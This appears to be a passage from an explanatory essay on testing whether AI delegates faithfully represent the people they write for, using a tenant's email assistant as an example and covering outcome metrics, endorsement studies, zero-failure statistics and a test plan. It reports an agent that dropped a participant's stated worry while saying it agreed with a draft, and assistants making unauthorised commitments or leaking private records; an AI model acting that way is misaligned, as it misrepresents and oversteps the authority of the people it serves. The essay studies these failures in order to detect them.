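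An average can also hide errors about unusual people. If 90 of 100 tenants would apologise for late rent, an assistant that always apologises scores 90% but is wrong about all ten who wouldn't. Those ten most need an assistant that follows their notes. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for people whose choices differ from the majority's, and recruit enough of them to make the figure meaningful, since with only ten, one lucky guess raises it by ten percentage points.

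### Reaching the same outcome

Requiring a system to match the person's words may be too strict. Sam would probably treat "I'll pay on the 14th" and "You'll get my payment on the 14th" alike. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) therefore defines representation by its results. An agent represents someone well if replacing the person with the agent leaves the expected outcome of the process equally good for those involved.

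They consider three standards. The strictest requires the agents to choose each possible remark, in every situation, with the same probability as the people. A looser one requires every step of the process to have the same expected effect. The loosest, which they prefer, looks only at the expected payoffs at the end. Agents that meet the strictest standard always meet the other two, but an agent can meet the loosest while phrasing things quite differently. In practice no agent is a perfect match, so they measure the gap:

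D = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here π* is how the real people behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when agents replace some or all of them. The mechanism τ, such as a vote or a mediator, turns what everyone says into an outcome ω. Q gives the value of that outcome to each participant, E is the average over possible outcomes, and L measures how far apart the averages under π* and π̃ are. Jarrett and colleagues call D "representativity", although a lower D means better representation, and zero means the agents are perfect substitutes.

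D is the maximum gap across settings because an agent may do well in one setting and badly in another. Suppose getting an engineer within a week is worth 10 to the tenant. With an easy-going landlord, the tenant's own email succeeds 80% of the time and the assistant's 75%, so the expected values are 8 and 7.5. With a stricter landlord who ignores soft requests, the tenant's email still succeeds 80% of the time but the assistant's only 50%, so the expected values are 8 and 5. The gaps are 0.5 and 3, so D is 3. Averaging the gaps would make the assistant look better than it is for tenants with strict landlords.

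In the experiment, groups of three to five people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. An AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on these criticisms and then used the models' criticisms in place of the real ones. A separate model estimated how much each participant would agree with the revised statement.

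The estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained agents replaced one person or the whole group, and it fell clearly more with untrained agents. But when another model compared the revised statements, replacing a single person made about the same difference whichever agent took over. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms.

An agent can pass this test even when it leaves out something the person wanted to say. One participant accepted some form of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people and their money abroad. The smaller trained agent left out this worry and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". If the mediator would have disregarded the worry anyway, the omission doesn't affect the outcome, and the participant counts as well represented. The participant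 might disagree, having wanted at least to raise it.

An outcome test also doesn't measure anything its payoffs leave out. Sam may send an engineer just as quickly after reading that the tenant is in hospital, but the tenant has lost some privacy. The estimates of agreement are also limited because they come from a model, and no participant saw the revised statements that the agents helped to produce. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the firmest basis for deciding whether an agent represents someone.

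### Asking the person

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans each take part in three exercises that divided a budget among four priorities on an AI topic such as privacy or deepfakes. In one exercise, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then joined a discussion on their behalf. In the third, an AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

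Participants gave these an average satisfaction of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 respectively. They generally agreed that their agent represented their opinions accurately and said nothing they wouldn't have said. These answers explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and using an agent, so people seem to value taking part for other reasons. One said the process gave them "no agency", and another thought the agent had been "steamrolled".

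People can give this kind of approval after being persuaded. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points during the exercise with a representative. When asked afterwards whether the agent spoke for them, people may compare what it said with opinions they have only just adopted. Testers can address this by recording people's views beforehand, as Anthis and colleagues did for the budgets, and having them judge the agent against that record.

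A high rating can also reflect politeness. People who scored higher on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, were more satisfied with all three exercises. People also liked agents that pushed harder for their preferences, so they may rate a determined advocate above an accurate one. Ratings also can't reveal a loss that the person has no way to see, such as the worse prices that went unnoticed in Project Deal.

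Ratings are more informative when people also rate a decoy. The tester shows people the text their delegate wrote for them and another it wrote for somebody else, without saying which is which. In an earlier part of the study by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people rated policies that agents had drafted. They found the rule they most wanted in 90.3% of the policies from their own group's discussion and in 68.6% of the policies from discussions in which nobody had represented them. The useful figure is the difference of about 22 points.

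Two delegates can state the same position accurately and still serve their principals unequally. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget when their instructions called for longer messages. A parallel experiment with only Gemini models found a similar effect. Each extra ten words in the target length moved the group's budget 0.36 percentage points closer to what the represented person wanted. At that rate, raising the target from 5 to 100 words, the full range tested, would move the budget about 3.4 points closer. Having a representative at all moved it 6.2 points closer, so a setting that most users would never think about could matter more than half as much as being represented.

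The 746 people weren't part of that experiment, and agents may respond to long messages differently from human readers. The result still matters for expansion, because someone who types five phrases hasn't chosen the message's length. If the assistant always wrote at length for one tenant and briefly for another, both could endorse every word without realising that one had an advantage.

Outside a study, the principal might never be asked whether the system represents them. Habermolt tries to solve this with a weekly email. A model takes each opinion, ranking or statement that the user hasn't reviewed, compares it with the agent's memory of that user, and estimates the risk that it misrepresents them. The riskiest one becomes the headline of the email, with a link to a page where the user can edit it, withdraw it or ask the agent to rewrite it. This uses people's attention sensibly, but it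 can't catch an error in the memory itself, because an opinion based on a false memory will still match that memory.

Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content or may not have looked, so the lack of revisions doesn't show that they endorsed what was submitted. Low and colleagues suggest asking people who do make a change whether the agent got their view wrong or they have changed their mind, which would keep cases of persuasion out of the error count. They also note that correcting an agent's memory doesn't correct opinions it has already submitted elsewhere.

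People who help build their own agent may be especially poor judges of it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents: participation may drive overtrust* (2026) describes interviews in which people refined a summary of their preferences and then rated how well the agent represented them. The researchers planned to give the agent and the person the same survey and compare their answers. Checking the ratings against that comparison would show whether the people who trust their agents most have the most accurate ones.

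### What a clean record proves

Suppose the assistant writes 300 emails and none contains an unauthorised commitment. The true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each email has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, if n independent runs produce no failures, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

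which is close to 3/n once n is reasonably large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1% sounds low, but a service that sends 10,000 emails a month would make 100 promises a month that nobody authorised.

The runs must be independent. Running Jo's note 300 times shows only how the assistant handles that note. Running thirty notes ten times each is better, but if the assistant goes wrong on one run of a note, it will probably go wrong on other runs of the same note. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per note and r is the correlation between runs of the same note. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the highest plausible rate rises to more than 5%.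 Testers can avoid this problem by writing 300 different notes and running each one once.

If a checker misses a third of unauthorised commitments, roughly the share of unsupported answers that GPT-5 missed as a judge, it could find none in 300 emails even when the true rate is about 1.5% of emails.

Comparing two assistants takes far more data. A tester would need about 2,300 emails from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that one makes unauthorised commitments in 2% of emails and the other in 1%.

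### A test plan

A developer can run the tests below in order, starting with those that need no volunteers. If an assistant fails one, the developer should fix the assistant before paying for the next test.

1. **Empty notes.** Run the assistant 50 times without a note. It should ask what to say. Then make it write anyway, and list the apologies, reasons and promises that keep appearing.
2. **Changed notes.** Write 20 pairs of notes for each kind of change, covering facts, tone and strength of opinion. A model can do a first round of matching, but people should do the final one. Use at least 200 pairs to test for leaks from private records.
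3. **Unauthorised commitments.** Write 300 different notes and include many that tempt the assistant, such as a landlord's message that demands a late fee. Label every claim and have a person read all the commitments. After fixing a failure, use new notes, because the old ones would now show only that the assistant can handle those cases.
4. **Differences between people.** Collect notes from 30 volunteers who imagine the same situation but want to handle it differently. Ask readers to match each email to a description of what its principal wanted.
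5. **Prediction.** Have volunteers write their own full emails before they see the assistant's, since a draft could influence what they write. Recruit extra people with unusual preferences and report their results separately. Ask some volunteers to write again a month later.
6. **Endorsement.** Show the same volunteers the assistant's email and a decoy based on somebody else's note. Ask them to mark every sentence they wouldn't have said, and compare their answers with the emails they wrote earlier.
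7. **Outcomes.** Randomly give landlords either a tenant's own email or the assistant's version, and ask what they would do next and what they now believe about the tenant. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who would send an engineer takes about 290 landlords for each version.

The developer should repeat the first three tests whenever the model changes, because an update can alter the assistant's habits even if its instructions stay the same. Before letting the assistant send emails that nobody reviews, the developer should also run it for a few weeks with people who still read every draft. Their corrections will reveal mistakes that none of the invented notes triggered, and the developer can turn each one into a new note for the third test.
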